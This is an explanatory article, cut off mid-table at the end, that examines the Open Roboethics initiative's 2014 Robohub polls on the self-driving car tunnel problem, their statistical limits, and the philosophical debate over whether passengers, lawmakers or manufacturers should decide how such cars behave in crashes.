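# The Open Roboethics Polls on the Self-Driving Car Tunnel Problem

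## What is the tunnel problem, and how did it become a public poll?

The tunnel problem is a thought experiment about self-driving cars. Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, described it in *An ethical dilemma*, published on 11 June 2014 on Robohub, a website where robotics experts write for the public. You are travelling in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road, fast approaching a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child tries to run across the road but trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel, killing you. Millar allowed no other options and asked, "How should the car react?"

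That same week, the Open Roboethics initiative (ORi), a robot ethics think tank, polled Robohub's readers online about the scenario. About 113 people answered, and most said the car should drive on and kill the child. Although the poll was small and informal, journalists reported the figures, and Millar used them in arguing about who should control such a car.

Millar called his scenario a modified trolley problem. The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle kills. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the first version. As the science news service Inside Science retells it, you are driving a trolley whose brakes have failed, and you can steer it onto a track where it will kill one person or a track where it will kill five. Later philosophers gave the decision to a bystander at a switch, or asked whether someone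 may push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save the five. Most people approve of using the switch but not of pushing the man, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Philosophers compare cases like these to find out which features of a choice matter morally.

Millar kept Foot's forced choice but changed several other things. Foot's driver can decide by comparing five deaths with one. In the tunnel, one person dies whichever way the car goes, so the answer has to rest on something other than the number of deaths, such as the child's age, whether the child should have been on the road, or what the passenger is owed. Foot's driver also survives either way, whereas Millar's "you" is one of the two people who may die. Finally, someone makes the decision beforehand, in no danger and with plenty of time to think, by writing the instruction that the car follows. Millar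 thought this gave an old classroom puzzle practical urgency, because designers would have to program some response.

If the answer is programmed into the car in advance, someone other than the person inside can choose it. Millar therefore asked how designers should program a car to react in a situation like this, and who should decide how it reacts. He complained that the media had discussed the first question a great deal and the second hardly at all. He had already worked on the second that spring in *Proxy Prudence*, a paper for We Robot, a conference on robot law and policy. Its abstract describes some robots as moral proxies, meaning that they act on a person's behalf. One example is a self-driving car that swerves when every possible outcome harms someone. Millar asked on whose behalf such a car acts, and on whose behalf it should. In many cases, his answer was the person inside.

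### The people behind the poll

AJung Moon, who co-founded the Open Roboethics Institute (ORi), was then a doctoral student in mechanical engineering at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. She was building robots that use gestures to settle small conflicts with people. When one of them reached for the same object as a person, it made short, jerky movements, as a hesitant person would. According to ORi's *About Us*, the group began in 2012 and ran public opinion polls until 2016 on cars, home robots and autonomous weapons.

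ORi put survey answers to an unusual use: training a robot. Moon described the project in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), which appeared on the same day as the first of the car polls. In the survey, a robot carrying mail needs an elevator, and a person is already in it or waiting for it. ORi wrote twelve versions of the scene, varying whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside or outside, and whether he or she was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair. Eight people ranked four things the robot might do: give way, do nothing, insist on taking the elevator, or explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry. ORi then used the rankings to train a learning algorithm, which earned a reward when it picked the behavior that people liked best, and loaded the result onto a real robot. The robot started a conversation when the mail was urgent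 and gave way when it was not.

Moon presented the study as a pilot for a method, and its eight respondents were too few to show much about public morality. But the study shows why an engineering student would poll strangers about ethics. She and her colleagues thought that users, policymakers, industry and academics should all have a say in how a robot behaves, and that their answers could be used directly in its design.

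Millar, Camilla Bassani, Fausto Ferreira and Shalaleh Rismani joined Moon in analyzing and writing up the tunnel poll. Bassani and Ferreira had also worked on the elevator project. When ORi became a nonprofit organization in 2017, Moon, Millar and Rismani were its directors. In June 2014, Millar supplied the scenario, argued in public for one answer to the "who" question, and helped interpret what the respondents said about it.

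Robohub gave ORi an audience, most of whom were technology enthusiasts or worked in technology, as ORi acknowledged when it reported its first car poll. The site is a non-profit platform where researchers describe their own work with help from editors. In a 2015 post, *Robohub turns three!*, it reported 49,926 unique visitors for September 2014.

### A poll every other Tuesday

The tunnel poll was part of a series that ORi began on 29 April 2014 with the first Robohub *Reader poll* (2014). In that first poll, ORi asked general questions about autonomous cars and requested readers' help "in shaping the future of the technology". The poll received 114 responses in two weeks. When ORi reported the results in Robohub's *What do people think about autonomous cars?* (2014), it promised a new poll every other Tuesday. During May and June, it tended to publish one poll's results on a Monday and open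 the next poll the following day.

Each topic grew partly out of the one before. In the middle of May, ORi asked whether people without a license should be able to ride alone in an autonomous car. The answers depended a good deal on the rider. While 52% opposed letting children ride alone, 67% accepted it for unlicensed seniors and 58% for legally blind people. ORi repeated these figures in Robohub's *If drinking and driving, ride the car that doesn't need your input* (2014). It concluded that people were thinking about responsibility. Its next poll asked who should be responsible for a speeding ticket when the car was driving itself, and ORi reported the responses in Robohub's *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?* (2014). The results came out on 9 June, and the tunnel poll opened the next day.

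In July, ORi returned to the subject of crashes, prompted by a *WIRED* article by Patrick Lin, a professor who writes on the ethics of robot cars. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) covers the resulting poll. One question was whether a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists should pick the one wearing a helmet. Other polls covered much lighter subjects, such as how people would like to talk to their cars. The series ended on 15 September with Robohub's *Impact of robocars perceived as net positive even if jobs are displaced* (2014). In that poll, 73% of respondents expected autonomous cars to displace more jobs than they created, but 90% still expected the cars to be good for society.

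The tunnel poll itself ran to this timetable:

- **10 June:** ORi opened the poll with a short introduction, Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014), under a headline that asked who should die if a death is unavoidable.
- **11 June:** Robohub published Millar's article, with a link to the poll.
- **23 June:** ORi reported the votes.
- **30 June:** ORi reported the reasons that people had given for them.

The link to the poll appeared in the Robohub article soon after the scenario and before most of Millar's case against letting designers decide. Readers who clicked at once would have voted before reading that case, while those who finished the article first would have just read Millar's claim that designers have no authority to settle the matter. ORi did not separate the two groups in its results, or say how many people reached the poll some other way.

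### What ORi asked

ORi listed the poll questions in its first report, *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (Robohub, 2014). It asked respondents to imagine themselves as the passenger and say whether the car should continue straight or swerve. ORi then asked, "How hard was it for you to answer the Tunnel Problem question?", and reported the answers as easy, moderately difficult or difficult. The next question was "Who should determine how the car responds?", and the main options were the passenger, lawmakers, and the manufacturer or designer. ORi also recorded respondents' age and gender.

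ORi asked respondents to explain both their choice of who should die and their choice of who should decide. Sorting these replies took longer than counting votes, so ORi published them a week later in Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014). Asking for reasons is the most useful part of the design, because percentages alone would hide differences between people who voted the same way. Two people can both vote to swerve, one because a child has more years to live and the other because he couldn't bear the guilt of surviving.

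The scenario that ORi printed with its results is close to Millar's, but it adds the sentence "You are the only passenger of the car." A parent reading Millar's version might picture two children in the back seat, whom swerving would also endanger. The added sentence rules this out, so the choice is only between your life and that of the child in the road.

The two versions also word the outcomes differently. Millar's car could "hit and kill the child", while ORi's could "continue straight, thereby hitting and killing the child". The child dies in both, but in ORi's wording the death follows from the car carrying on as it was, so swerving looks more like an intervention. Many people judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they let happen, so the phrase may have nudged some respondents towards going straight, though the effect could be negligible. ORi reported results for only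 one wording, so the effect cannot be measured from its results.

The wording also changed in smaller ways. Millar's car was "fast approaching" the tunnel, while ORi's was only "approaching" it, which makes it slightly easier to think the car might brake in time. Millar mostly wrote about "drivers", which sounds like people who are already in charge, while ORi offered its respondents "the passenger" as a possible decision-maker.

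### An earlier survey that collected reasons

Moon had asked for reasons alongside votes before. In *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (2011, in print 2012), Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos reported an internet survey of 300 people on nine questions about robots. They used N-Reasons, a platform that the Centre for Applied Ethics at the University of British Columbia had developed. Each page described a robot and posed a question. Respondents answered yes, no or neutral and had to give a reason, either by writing one or by voting for one that an earlier respondent had written.

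Respondents could vote for each other's reasons, which kept the material manageable. Early respondents wrote most of the entries, and later ones nearly always found that somebody had already made their point. Three coders, with backgrounds in philosophy, English and engineering, each grouped the entries by idea on their own before comparing results. The researchers recruited volunteers through blogs, Facebook groups and mailing lists. To test whether expertise affected the answers, they reserved some versions of the survey for experts or for lay people and opened another to both. They randomly assigned people who were eligible for more than one version. They found no clear difference in the answers.

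Two questions about the Predator, a military drone, show what respondents' reasons added to the percentages. When a human flew the drone by remote control, 35% of respondents favored arming it and 53% opposed it. When the drone was fully autonomous, support for developing an armed version fell to 9% and opposition rose to 81%. The percentages alone don't explain why more people opposed the autonomous version. Some trusted the machine less, but a quarter of the votes against it were for the reason that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, an objection that better engineering would not answer.

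Like the earlier survey, the tunnel poll asked people for both a vote and a reason. It was otherwise simpler, as ORi's reports mention no voting on other people's reasons and no random assignment to groups. It also had no neutral answer, and results from the earlier survey suggest that this could matter. One of that survey's nine questions was a trolley problem in which a robot controls a train and can turn it onto a side track. About 34% of respondents said that the robot should turn the train, 22% said that it should not, and 44% chose neutral. The most popular neutral reason was that the train should have sensors so that it stops for an obstruction. The most popular reason for voting no was similar, that the robot should stop the train. These people were objecting to having only two options more than they were undecided between them. A Robohub reader with the same objection to the tunnel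 problem had to first choose who should die, and could object only when giving a reason.

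## What did respondents choose, and how much do the figures show?

In the tunnel poll, 64% of respondents voted for the car to go straight and 36% for it to swerve. Nearly half found the question easy. Of the respondents, 43% were aged 25 to 34. ORi counted 93 men and 20 women, a total of 113, but it also quoted a "Participant 114", so at least one person may not have stated a gender.

ORi published the votes on Robohub as percentages, without headcounts or margins of error. The headcounts in the table and the calculations that follow are the author's own and assume 113 answers.

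| Question | Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should the car react? | Go straight and kill the child | 64% | 72 |
| | Swerve and kill the passenger | 36% | 41 |
| How hard was it to answer? | Easy | 48% | 54 |
| | Moderately difficult | 28% | 32 |
| | Difficult | 24% | 27 |
| Who should decide? | Passenger | 44% | 50 |
| | Lawmakers | 33% | 37 |
| | Manufacturer or designer | 12% | 14 |
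| | Not reported | 11% | 12 |

About half of each side called the question easy (47% of those who voted to go straight and about 51% of those who voted to swerve), although ORi had expected most people to struggle with it. ORi inferred that people on both sides were fairly confident, and that whoever programs a real car probably can't ignore the minority who would have it swerve. But "easy" is weak evidence of confidence. Some people may have been sure of their answer, while others may have found the question easy because nothing depends on a click in an online poll. The two groups are also small, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 19 points, and the poll could have missed quite a large gap in how hard each side found the choice.

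### The reasons people gave

A week later, ORi published a breakdown of the written reasons on Robohub. Among people who would go straight, the most common reason (32%) was that the child was at fault for being in a dangerous place. Another 20% said a car should always put its own passenger first, and some of them felt that owning the car entitled them to this. "I bought the car. It should protect me," one wrote. A further 13% wanted the same rule because they thought fewer people would buy cars that might sacrifice them. They thought this would leave society worse off, apparently because they expected autonomous cars to have fewer accidents. Another 13% said they liked living and would always choose their own life over someone else's. Less common reasons were that an adult's life is worth more economically (5%) and that swerving might cause a bigger accident (2%).

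These people voted the same way but might disagree if the scenario changed slightly. Someone who blamed the child might want the car to swerve for a child on a marked crossing. Someone worried about sales might vote differently after learning that buyers didn't care. Only the people who preferred their own lives, and those who wanted the passenger always protected, gave reasons that would clearly apply to other crashes.

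Among people who would swerve, 36% gave altruistic reasons, such as always choosing a child's life over their own. Some of them reasoned that an adult inside a car might survive the crash, although the scenario ruled that out. They were accepting a risk of death, which is easier to accept than certain death. Another 14% said the child had more years left to live, and 14% said the car should do what a person would do, which they took to be swerving. Another 11% said the guilt of surviving would be too much, and 11% argued that passengers accept a risk by getting into the car, which ORi called an implicit "risk contract". The last 14% gave no reason for their choice but said the car should be able to slow down in time.

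Blaming the child and the risk contract are both arguments for putting the loss on whoever took the risk, which is the child in the road in the first argument and the person in the car in the second.

Of the reasons respondents gave for letting the passenger decide, 55% were about the freedom to make life-and-death decisions for oneself. Another 14% were about distrust of the technology, 12% about the passenger being the person most affected, and 10% about ownership of the car. Being most affected is an odd reason in the tunnel problem, since the child is affected just as much and gets no say. One respondent suggested that buyers already make a moral choice when they pick a manufacturer, because different companies may build different values into their cars.

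Respondents who wanted lawmakers to decide split fairly evenly among three main reasons: lawmakers would be fairer and more impartial than passengers or manufacturers (30%), their decisions had the most democratic legitimacy (27%), and all cars should follow the same rules (27%). Another 12% saw the problem as a legal one and therefore as lawmakers' job. Of those who preferred manufacturers, 63% cited the companies' expertise and 13% said that lawmakers should never be trusted.

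The percentages for reasons rest on even fewer people than the votes do. One person out of 72 is 1% and two are 3%, so the 2% who feared a bigger accident cannot be a share of everyone who voted to go straight. ORi probably counted only the people who gave a usable reason. If it put each person under one reason, the rounding gives away roughly how many there were:

- **Swerving:** the shares fit 28 or 36 answers, so each 14% is four or five people.
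- **Lawmakers:** the shares fit 33 answers, and the gap between 30% and 27% is then a single person.
- **Manufacturers:** the shares fit eight answers, which means that five people cited expertise and one distrusted lawmakers.

Lists this short can show what kinds of argument people make, but not which argument is most common in the wider population. The list for manufacturers barely shows which is most common even among Robohub's readers.

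### How much could be chance?

Suppose for a moment that ORi had drawn its 113 respondents at random. Its 64% would then carry a margin of error of about 9 points, by the standard formula:

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 113) ≈ 0.09

If ORi repeated such a poll many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 9 points of the true figure for the whole population. The true share in favor of going straight would probably be between 55% and 73%, which is still a majority.

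The lead of passengers over lawmakers would not. It is 11 points, and a lead has a wider margin than a single share, because a sample that happens to contain too many supporters of one answer will tend to contain too few supporters of the other. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a rule of thumb that the margin on a lead is about twice the margin on one share. The exact calculation here is:

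1.96 × √((0.44 + 0.33 − 0.11²) ÷ 113) ≈ 0.16

Passengers led lawmakers by 11 points, but with a margin of error of 16 points, the true result could be anything from a 5-point lead for lawmakers to a 27-point lead for passengers. The poll therefore doesn't establish that people would rather have passengers decide than lawmakers. It better supports the finding that few people wanted manufacturers to decide. Manufacturers trailed lawmakers by 21 points, with a margin of error of about 12, and trailed passengers by more.

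ORi also noticed that nobody aged 45 or over chose lawmakers, although younger people often did. It didn't report how many respondents were that old. If older people had supported lawmakers at the same 33% rate as everyone else, a group of five would contain no supporters about 13% of the time. That chance falls below 5% only in groups of eight or more. Even in a group that large, ORi was comparing several answers across several age groups, so some striking pattern was likely to appear by chance.

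### Who answered?

All these margins are best-case figures, because ORi polled volunteers rather than a random sample. It posted an open invitation, Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), and counted whoever responded. The American Association for Public Opinion Research considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for such a sample, as Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, reminded pollsters at the association's conference. Pew Research Center (2018) explains that a random sample's margin follows from the mathematics of random selection. With volunteers, a pollster has to assume something about who would respond if the poll ran again, and ORi had no basis for such an assumption.

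Robohub (2014) reported more than 50,000 unique visitors a month that June, so the 113 respondents amounted to roughly one for every 440 visitors. The main problem is that people who choose to answer a question about killing a child may differ from people who scroll past it. The small sample matters less, since 113 visitors picked at random would represent the site's readership tolerably well. Collecting ten thousand answers in the same way would shrink the margins of error without fixing the self-selection.

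The effect of the imbalance between men and women is easier to estimate. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, gave Czech respondents a close copy of the tunnel problem, with a man in the road instead of a child. When the respondent was the passenger, 79% of men and 65% of women chose to have the car hit him, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. ORi didn't publish men's and women's votes separately, but 82% of its respondents were male. If the gap between them was the same size, a sample with equal numbers of men and women would have voted about 60% for going straight instead of 64%. The shortage of women therefore probably made the majority slightly larger but didn't create it.

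Enthusiasm for technology is harder to correct for. In ORi's first poll, reported on Robohub in May 2014, 66% of respondents said they would pay over $3,000 extra for a fully autonomous car, and only 5% said they would never buy one. ORi compared this with a 2010 Accenture Research study, in which 51% of people would not have felt comfortable using such a car. ORi suggested that attitudes might have changed since then, or that its poll had attracted more people from the technology industry. In a later poll about home robots, reported in Robohub's *Poll shows bots seen more as appliance than companion* (2014), 43% said they might buy a robot just to try it out as an early adopter. ORi thought this might reflect Robohub's readership.

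People who look forward to owning an autonomous car may find it easier to imagine being inside one than in front of one. They may also worry more about anything that could discourage buyers. Both tendencies would increase the vote for going straight by an unknown amount. Technology workers may also trust manufacturers more than the public does, in which case the public's figure would probably be lower than 12%. This is a guess, because ORi had no comparison group.

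### The July crash poll

ORi opened its second poll about unavoidable crashes on 8 July with Robohub's *How should an autonomous car optimize crashes?* (2014), and reported the answers there two weeks later. It didn't say how many people took part, so a margin of error can't be calculated for these figures.

In the question about the two motorcyclists, hitting the rider with the helmet would probably do the least harm, because that rider is more likely to survive. Only 2% chose to hit that rider, and 10% chose the rider without a helmet. The most popular answer (45%) was that the car should only brake, whichever rider it then hit. 3% wanted a random number to decide, and 30% said that the car should not be able to detect helmets. Patrick Lin had pointed out in his *WIRED* article that targeting riders with helmets might discourage people from wearing them.

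ORi added up the last three groups and concluded that 78% had voted against cars using certain information in a crash. This reading is reasonable for the 30% and the 3%, but less certain for the 45%, because braking is also what a careful driver does. Some of those respondents may have chosen that option more for the braking than for leaving the outcome to chance.

The next question replaced the motorcyclists with an SUV and a compact car. Again the most common answer was to brake and do nothing else (37%), and 25% said that cars should not be able to detect the make or model of other cars. Another 20% chose to hit the SUV, which might absorb the impact better, and 3% chose the compact car. ORi suggested that the harm-minimizing answer was more popular here because neither driver had done anything wrong, whereas hitting the helmeted rider punishes the more responsible motorcyclist.

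ORi then asked whether a car may always choose to hit people who are breaking traffic laws over people who are obeying them; 70% said no and 20% said yes. Finally, it asked for a general rule. A majority (52%) wanted to minimize overall harm to pedestrians and passengers by spreading it out, 20% wanted to minimize harm to pedestrians even if passengers were harmed more, and 13% wanted the reverse.

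### Why did July look so different from June?

In June, 64% of respondents chose to protect the passenger over the child, but in July only 13% supported protecting passengers over pedestrians as a general rule. ORi called the contrast surprising and said explaining it would take more detailed investigation.

Part of the contrast arises because the two polls offered different answers. In July, 52% chose to minimize overall harm, an option June's respondents did not have. Both choices in the tunnel problem lead to the same number of deaths, and neither spreads the harm out. A person could therefore consistently vote to go straight in June and to minimize harm in July.

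Later research suggests that people readily avoid such choices when they can. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, added a "no preference" button to a set of crash dilemmas, and their 406 participants used it in 19% of cases. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people's apparent wish to value some lives over others came largely from being forced to choose.

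But the answer options don't fully explain the change between the polls. In June, 64% favored the passenger, compared with 39% of the third of July respondents who took a side. If July's poll was about the same size as June's, the pedestrians' 7-point lead among all July respondents could be chance, because the margin of error would be about 10 points. The drop in the passenger's share would be harder to attribute to chance, although people who take a side when they don't have to may be an unusual group.

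The word "you" may well explain the difference between the June and July results. June's respondents were choosing whether they themselves would die, while July's were setting a rule for passengers in general. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, tested the effect of perspective in four experiments with nearly 1,400 people. They randomly assigned participants to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those answering as passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, even with one life on each side. In that case, though, most participants overall still preferred to sacrifice the passenger, the opposite of ORi's June result.

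Other experiments have not found the effect. Tolmeijer and colleagues assigned participants the same three viewpoints, and they chose to swerve in 63% of cases as passengers, 64% as pedestrians and 61% as observers. The closest test of the tunnel problem itself comes from Zackova and Romportl. They randomly assigned people to say either what the car should do with them inside it or how they would vote in a referendum on the same crash. The share who would hit the man was 73% in the first group and 80% in the second. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what we would expect if "you" made people more selfish. By the author's calculation, their figures are consistent with "you" adding at most about 2 points to the vote for going straight. However, the referendum answers began by stating a principle, that cars "should protect passengers" or "should protect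 pedestrians", which may have drawn some extra votes to the passenger option. "You" may have changed some votes in June, but it is a weak explanation for a contrast of this size.

Fault is a more promising explanation for the difference between June and July. In June's scenario, a child had run into the road, while July's general question did not mention anyone's behavior. If 32% of everyone who voted to go straight blamed the child, and all of them would have swerved for a blameless one, the share going straight would fall from 64% to about 43%, close to the 39% in July. That is the largest effect the respondents' reasons allow, since some of those who blamed the child would surely have found another reason to save themselves. Tolmeijer and colleagues found a smaller shift. Their participants wanted the car to continue in 23% of cases when it had a green light and 14% when it had a red one.

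In July, 70% voted against targeting lawbreakers, which fits this explanation better than it first appears to. On the same assumption, the people who blamed the child made up about 20% of all June respondents, which is also the share who accepted targeting lawbreakers in July.

In the July poll, just over half of respondents wanted to minimize overall harm as a rule, yet only 2% would apply that rule to the motorcyclists and 20% to the SUV, a contrast ORi also noticed. These answers came from a single poll, so a change of audience can't explain the gap. People seem to endorse a general principle and then drop it when they see whom the car would hit. This could also explain why July's answers about a general rule differ from June's answers about a particular child.

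ORi's data can't be used to determine which of these explanations are correct. Between June and July, ORi changed who would die, whether anyone was to blame, which answers were available, and whether the question was about one crash or all of them. Volunteers were also recruited separately for each poll, an unknown number of people answered both, and each poll came with an article by a different philosopher. To isolate the effect of any one difference, ORi would have needed to randomly assign readers to versions that differed only in that respect.

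## How were the polls reported and used in the argument over who should decide?

Most of the attention in 2014 went to the tunnel problem, and writers who mentioned the poll usually gave it a sentence or two. In June, The Peak, Simon Fraser University's student newspaper, ran an item about the poll in its *University Briefs*, drawing on a story in The Ubyssey, the student paper at the University of British Columbia. The item described Millar's scenario but gave no results.

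In August, Millar, who had helped to analyze the poll results, wrote an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The article mentions the poll once, without figures. Millar wrote that "a recent poll suggests" that designers who assume moral authority risk making technology that is less ethical, or at least less trustworthy. Quartz reprinted the article, as did Live Science under the title *Should Robot Drivers Kill to Save a Child's Life?*, so all three outlets carried the same mention of the poll. Carleton University's *Philosophy Instructor on Robot Ethics* (2014) reported that Millar had also discussed the subject on The Wire, an Australian program.

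Millar had given the same warning on Robohub in June, in nearly the same words, as the conclusion of his own argument. The poll had no results at that point, but in August he credited the warning to it. ORi had not asked whether people would trust a car whose designers had made the choice, and no vote could show that a design is less ethical. The closest result on trust is that 14% of passenger supporters, perhaps seven people, said they distrusted the technology.

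Stokes (2014), in *The ethics of driverless cars*, an interview for Queen's University, reported that the tunnel problem had attracted "hundreds of thousands of readers and commenters". This figure, the largest in the coverage, refers to the audience for the scenario. Only about 113 people answered ORi's poll questions.

People sometimes changed the poll's figures slightly when they repeated them. Millar told Stokes that "a near majority" wanted the passenger to decide, when the figure was 44%. In Carleton University's *FASS Interview* (2015), the 36% who chose to swerve became "close to 40%". That rounding is harmless, but in the same interview Millar gave the 44% for passengers and the 12% for manufacturers and left out the 33% for lawmakers, so a reader would probably think that no other option came close to passengers. An essay in Semantron (2022) went much further and took the 12% to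 suggest that "the vast majority of the population" opposes letting engineers decide.

In 2014, Millar had commented on the support for lawmakers, telling Stokes he was surprised that so many people would trust politicians with a life-and-death decision. He said many of these people wanted cars to behave predictably, while others just wanted somebody else to make the decision. ORi's published breakdown supports the first reason but does not list the second. The four reasons it lists cover 96% of the answers.

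### Millar's case for the passenger

Millar's argument does not depend on the poll. He began from the claim that the tunnel problem has no correct answer. A designer who builds one outcome into every car acts as if there were one, but the choice can only be arbitrary.

Millar then argued that the choice is deeply personal. For the passenger, it is an end-of-life decision, and he thought much the same would hold if the passenger faced a serious injury instead of death. In medicine, patients make decisions like this themselves. A cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether staff should attempt CPR. The doctor may understand the treatment far better, but medical ethicists generally agree that doctors may not impose a decision except in very special circumstances. Doing so is paternalism, which is wrong because it takes away the patient's autonomy.

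Millar saw no reason to exempt designers from the same rule in the tunnel problem. He argued that if they decide for the passenger, they are guilty of paternalism by design, because knowing how to build the car doesn't give them the authority to decide whether the passenger should die to save a child.

Millar expected people to choose differently from one another. A very old driver might always sacrifice herself for a child, and an animal lover might hit the wall to spare a deer. He called these choices reasonable. The deer example shows how much he was willing to leave to the individual, since few people would want a manufacturer to make that choice for them.

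A car that needed users' instructions for every possible crash would be very hard to design, which could delay the reduction in crashes expected from autonomous cars. Hospitals face the same difficulty and don't seek explicit consent for everything. Millar therefore proposed a proportional approach, in which designers identify choices that would be paternalistic for them to make and ask users only about the serious ones. He did not specify how serious a choice must be before designers should ask.

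In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) developed the medical side of the argument using implanted heart defibrillators. He wrote that an ideal proxy makes no decisions and only passes on what the patient wants, but admitted that a practical gap remained between this theory and designing a device. His later *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* addresses engineers and keeps the central claim that hard moral cases require input from the user.

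### From public support to evidence of disagreement

ORi was the first to connect the poll to this argument. Its second Robohub report, which Millar co-wrote, described the results as consistent with his view that designers should not make certain decisions for users. The poll is weak support for that view because respondents said who they would prefer to decide, and their preference for passengers does not show that passengers have the right to decide.

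By September 2015, Millar was using the poll results to argue against hard-coding the majority's preference into cars. In the Carleton University interview, he imagined an engineer who thinks the tunnel problem is easy to solve by asking people what they want and programming the most popular answer. Millar responded by citing the people who chose the wall. He argued that even if most passengers want the car to save them, a car that always does so acts against the moral preferences of a large minority.

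This argument does not depend much on the exact figures. Even if only 27% of people would swerve, the bottom of the range for a random sample of that size, that would still be more than a quarter. The poll's figure could be further off because respondents chose to take part, but the Czech study with a man in the road also found a sizable minority who would not have the car hit him.

Disagreement alone doesn't tell us who should decide. People disagree about speed limits, for example, and legislators still set them. Millar therefore needs the medical analogy to argue that disagreement is a reason to let each passenger choose. His point about majorities also applies to the question of who decides, because about as many respondents wanted lawmakers or manufacturers to decide as wanted the passenger to. If 64% may not impose their answer on the other 36%, it is hard to see how 44% could impose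 passenger choice on the third who wanted lawmakers to decide.

### Lin's objection to adjustable settings

Patrick Lin, whose writing had prompted the July crash poll, attacked ethics settings in *WIRED* in August 2014, under a headline that called them a terrible idea. He cited the 44% and the 12% as a reason a manufacturer might give for offering one, since customers seem to want the choice. A company that lets customers choose might also hope to avoid blame for what the car does.

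Lin thought a company that let customers choose a car's settings would still be responsible for what those settings allowed. The problem would be worse if people could favor the rich over the poor or men over women. He also thought the customer would be in a worse position than an ordinary driver. We may excuse someone who grabs the wheel in a panic and hits a child, but someone who sets a car to put his own life first has decided in advance, with time to think, that another person will be hit. Lin compared this to the difference between manslaughter and murder.

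The following month, Millar proposed in *WIRED* that buyers choose an "ethics package" for their cars. He ruled out some packages, such as one that would swerve only to avoid males. That answers Lin's worry about discrimination, at least in the clearest cases, but it doesn't address the point about premeditation. The medical analogy may even strengthen that point, because informed consent requires people to understand what they are choosing.

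Lin's other remarks suggest that he had no simple answer to the tunnel problem. Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?* quotes him as not wanting his robot car to trade his life for one or two others. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, he suggests that whoever introduces a new risk to society should bear the brunt of it. The first remark favors driving on in the tunnel, while the second favors swerving into the wall.

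### What if there is a right answer?

The sexist package troubled Roger Crisp, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Tunnel Problem*, a July 2015 blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he asked why people's moral commitments should count only within a certain range if there is no right answer. He found it simpler to suppose that there is a right answer and we don't know what it is, although we know enough to rule some answers out. We might then still let individuals choose, as Millar wanted, but the reason would be that we don't know the right answer.

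Crisp then argued that this ignorance favors sparing the child, using an idea influenced by the philosopher William MacAskill. Suppose someone is driving an ordinary car towards the tunnel. Some people will say that driving on is unjust killing, and others that it is permissible, because the driver isn't responsible for the child being there and needn't sacrifice herself. But hardly anyone will say that turning into the wall is wrong. If she wants to minimize her chance of acting wrongly, she should turn. Crisp thought the argument also applied to driverless cars, and that they should therefore kill their users rather than innocent people in the road, other things being equal.

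Crisp added that someone might step out deliberately to make a car swerve. If cars could not tell such people from innocent ones, he wrote, perhaps they should all continue regardless, and parents should receive even firmer warnings about children playing near roads. The same argument could therefore lead to the opposite rule if the car's sensors could not make that distinction.

Two readers commenting on the post raised another reason to doubt the step from what a driver should do to what a car should do. We admire a driver who gives up her life because she chooses to. If a manufacturer programs the car to kill her, she hasn't made a sacrifice, and plenty of people would call that wrong, so the cautious option could also be a moral mistake. Crisp's argument still gives passengers a good reason to choose the wall, but it gives designers a much weaker reason to choose it for them.

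### The child has no say

Another reader of Crisp's post objected to the medical analogy because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks their own life, while the passenger's choice in the tunnel can kill somebody else. The reader suggested a closer medical case, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people would keep the organ, and nobody would call the arrangement fair to the other patient. The reader concluded that the decision has to be collective, which in practice means government regulation.

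Millar replied in the discussion that he had left out context because of magazine word limits, and he referred readers to his longer paper. He denied that he was simply advocating that owners override safety settings for their own benefit. His comment did not address the organ example. His defibrillator case doesn't do much to answer it either, because a patient who changes the settings doesn't usually put anyone else's life at risk.

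Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was that person's to make. Calling a fixed setting paternalistic therefore assumes that the passenger had the right to decide, which is the point in dispute.

Thoma also discusses another defense of passenger choice, that governments and companies should perhaps stay neutral where reasonable people disagree. One way to do that is to let individuals decide certain matters for themselves. This works well for religion or diet, but less well when the decision affects a stranger who may hold a different view. Millar's argument is much stronger for letting a passenger choose to swerve, which gives up her own life and so resembles refusing medical treatment, than for letting her choose to go straight, which kills the child.

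### The case for one setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would leave everyone worse off, including the people who chose them. Pan (2022) summarized their example in the presentation *Autonomous cars*. One person travels alone and two others share a second car, and each of the three is equally likely to be the one alone. The expected number of deaths in a dilemma is 1.5 if every car protects its own occupants and 1 if the law makes every car minimize deaths.

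These figures follow if a crash will kill everyone in one of the two cars and each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses. A selfish car with one occupant kills the two people in the other car, and a selfish car with two occupants kills one, so selfish cars kill an average of 1.5 people. A car that minimizes deaths always sacrifices the person traveling alone, so it kills one.

The risk to a single person, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, follows from the same assumptions. Her car's setting matters only when she is alone and her car is the one that chooses, because a car carrying two people spares them under either setting.

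| Johanna's chance of dying in a dilemma | Everyone else minimizes deaths | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimizes deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
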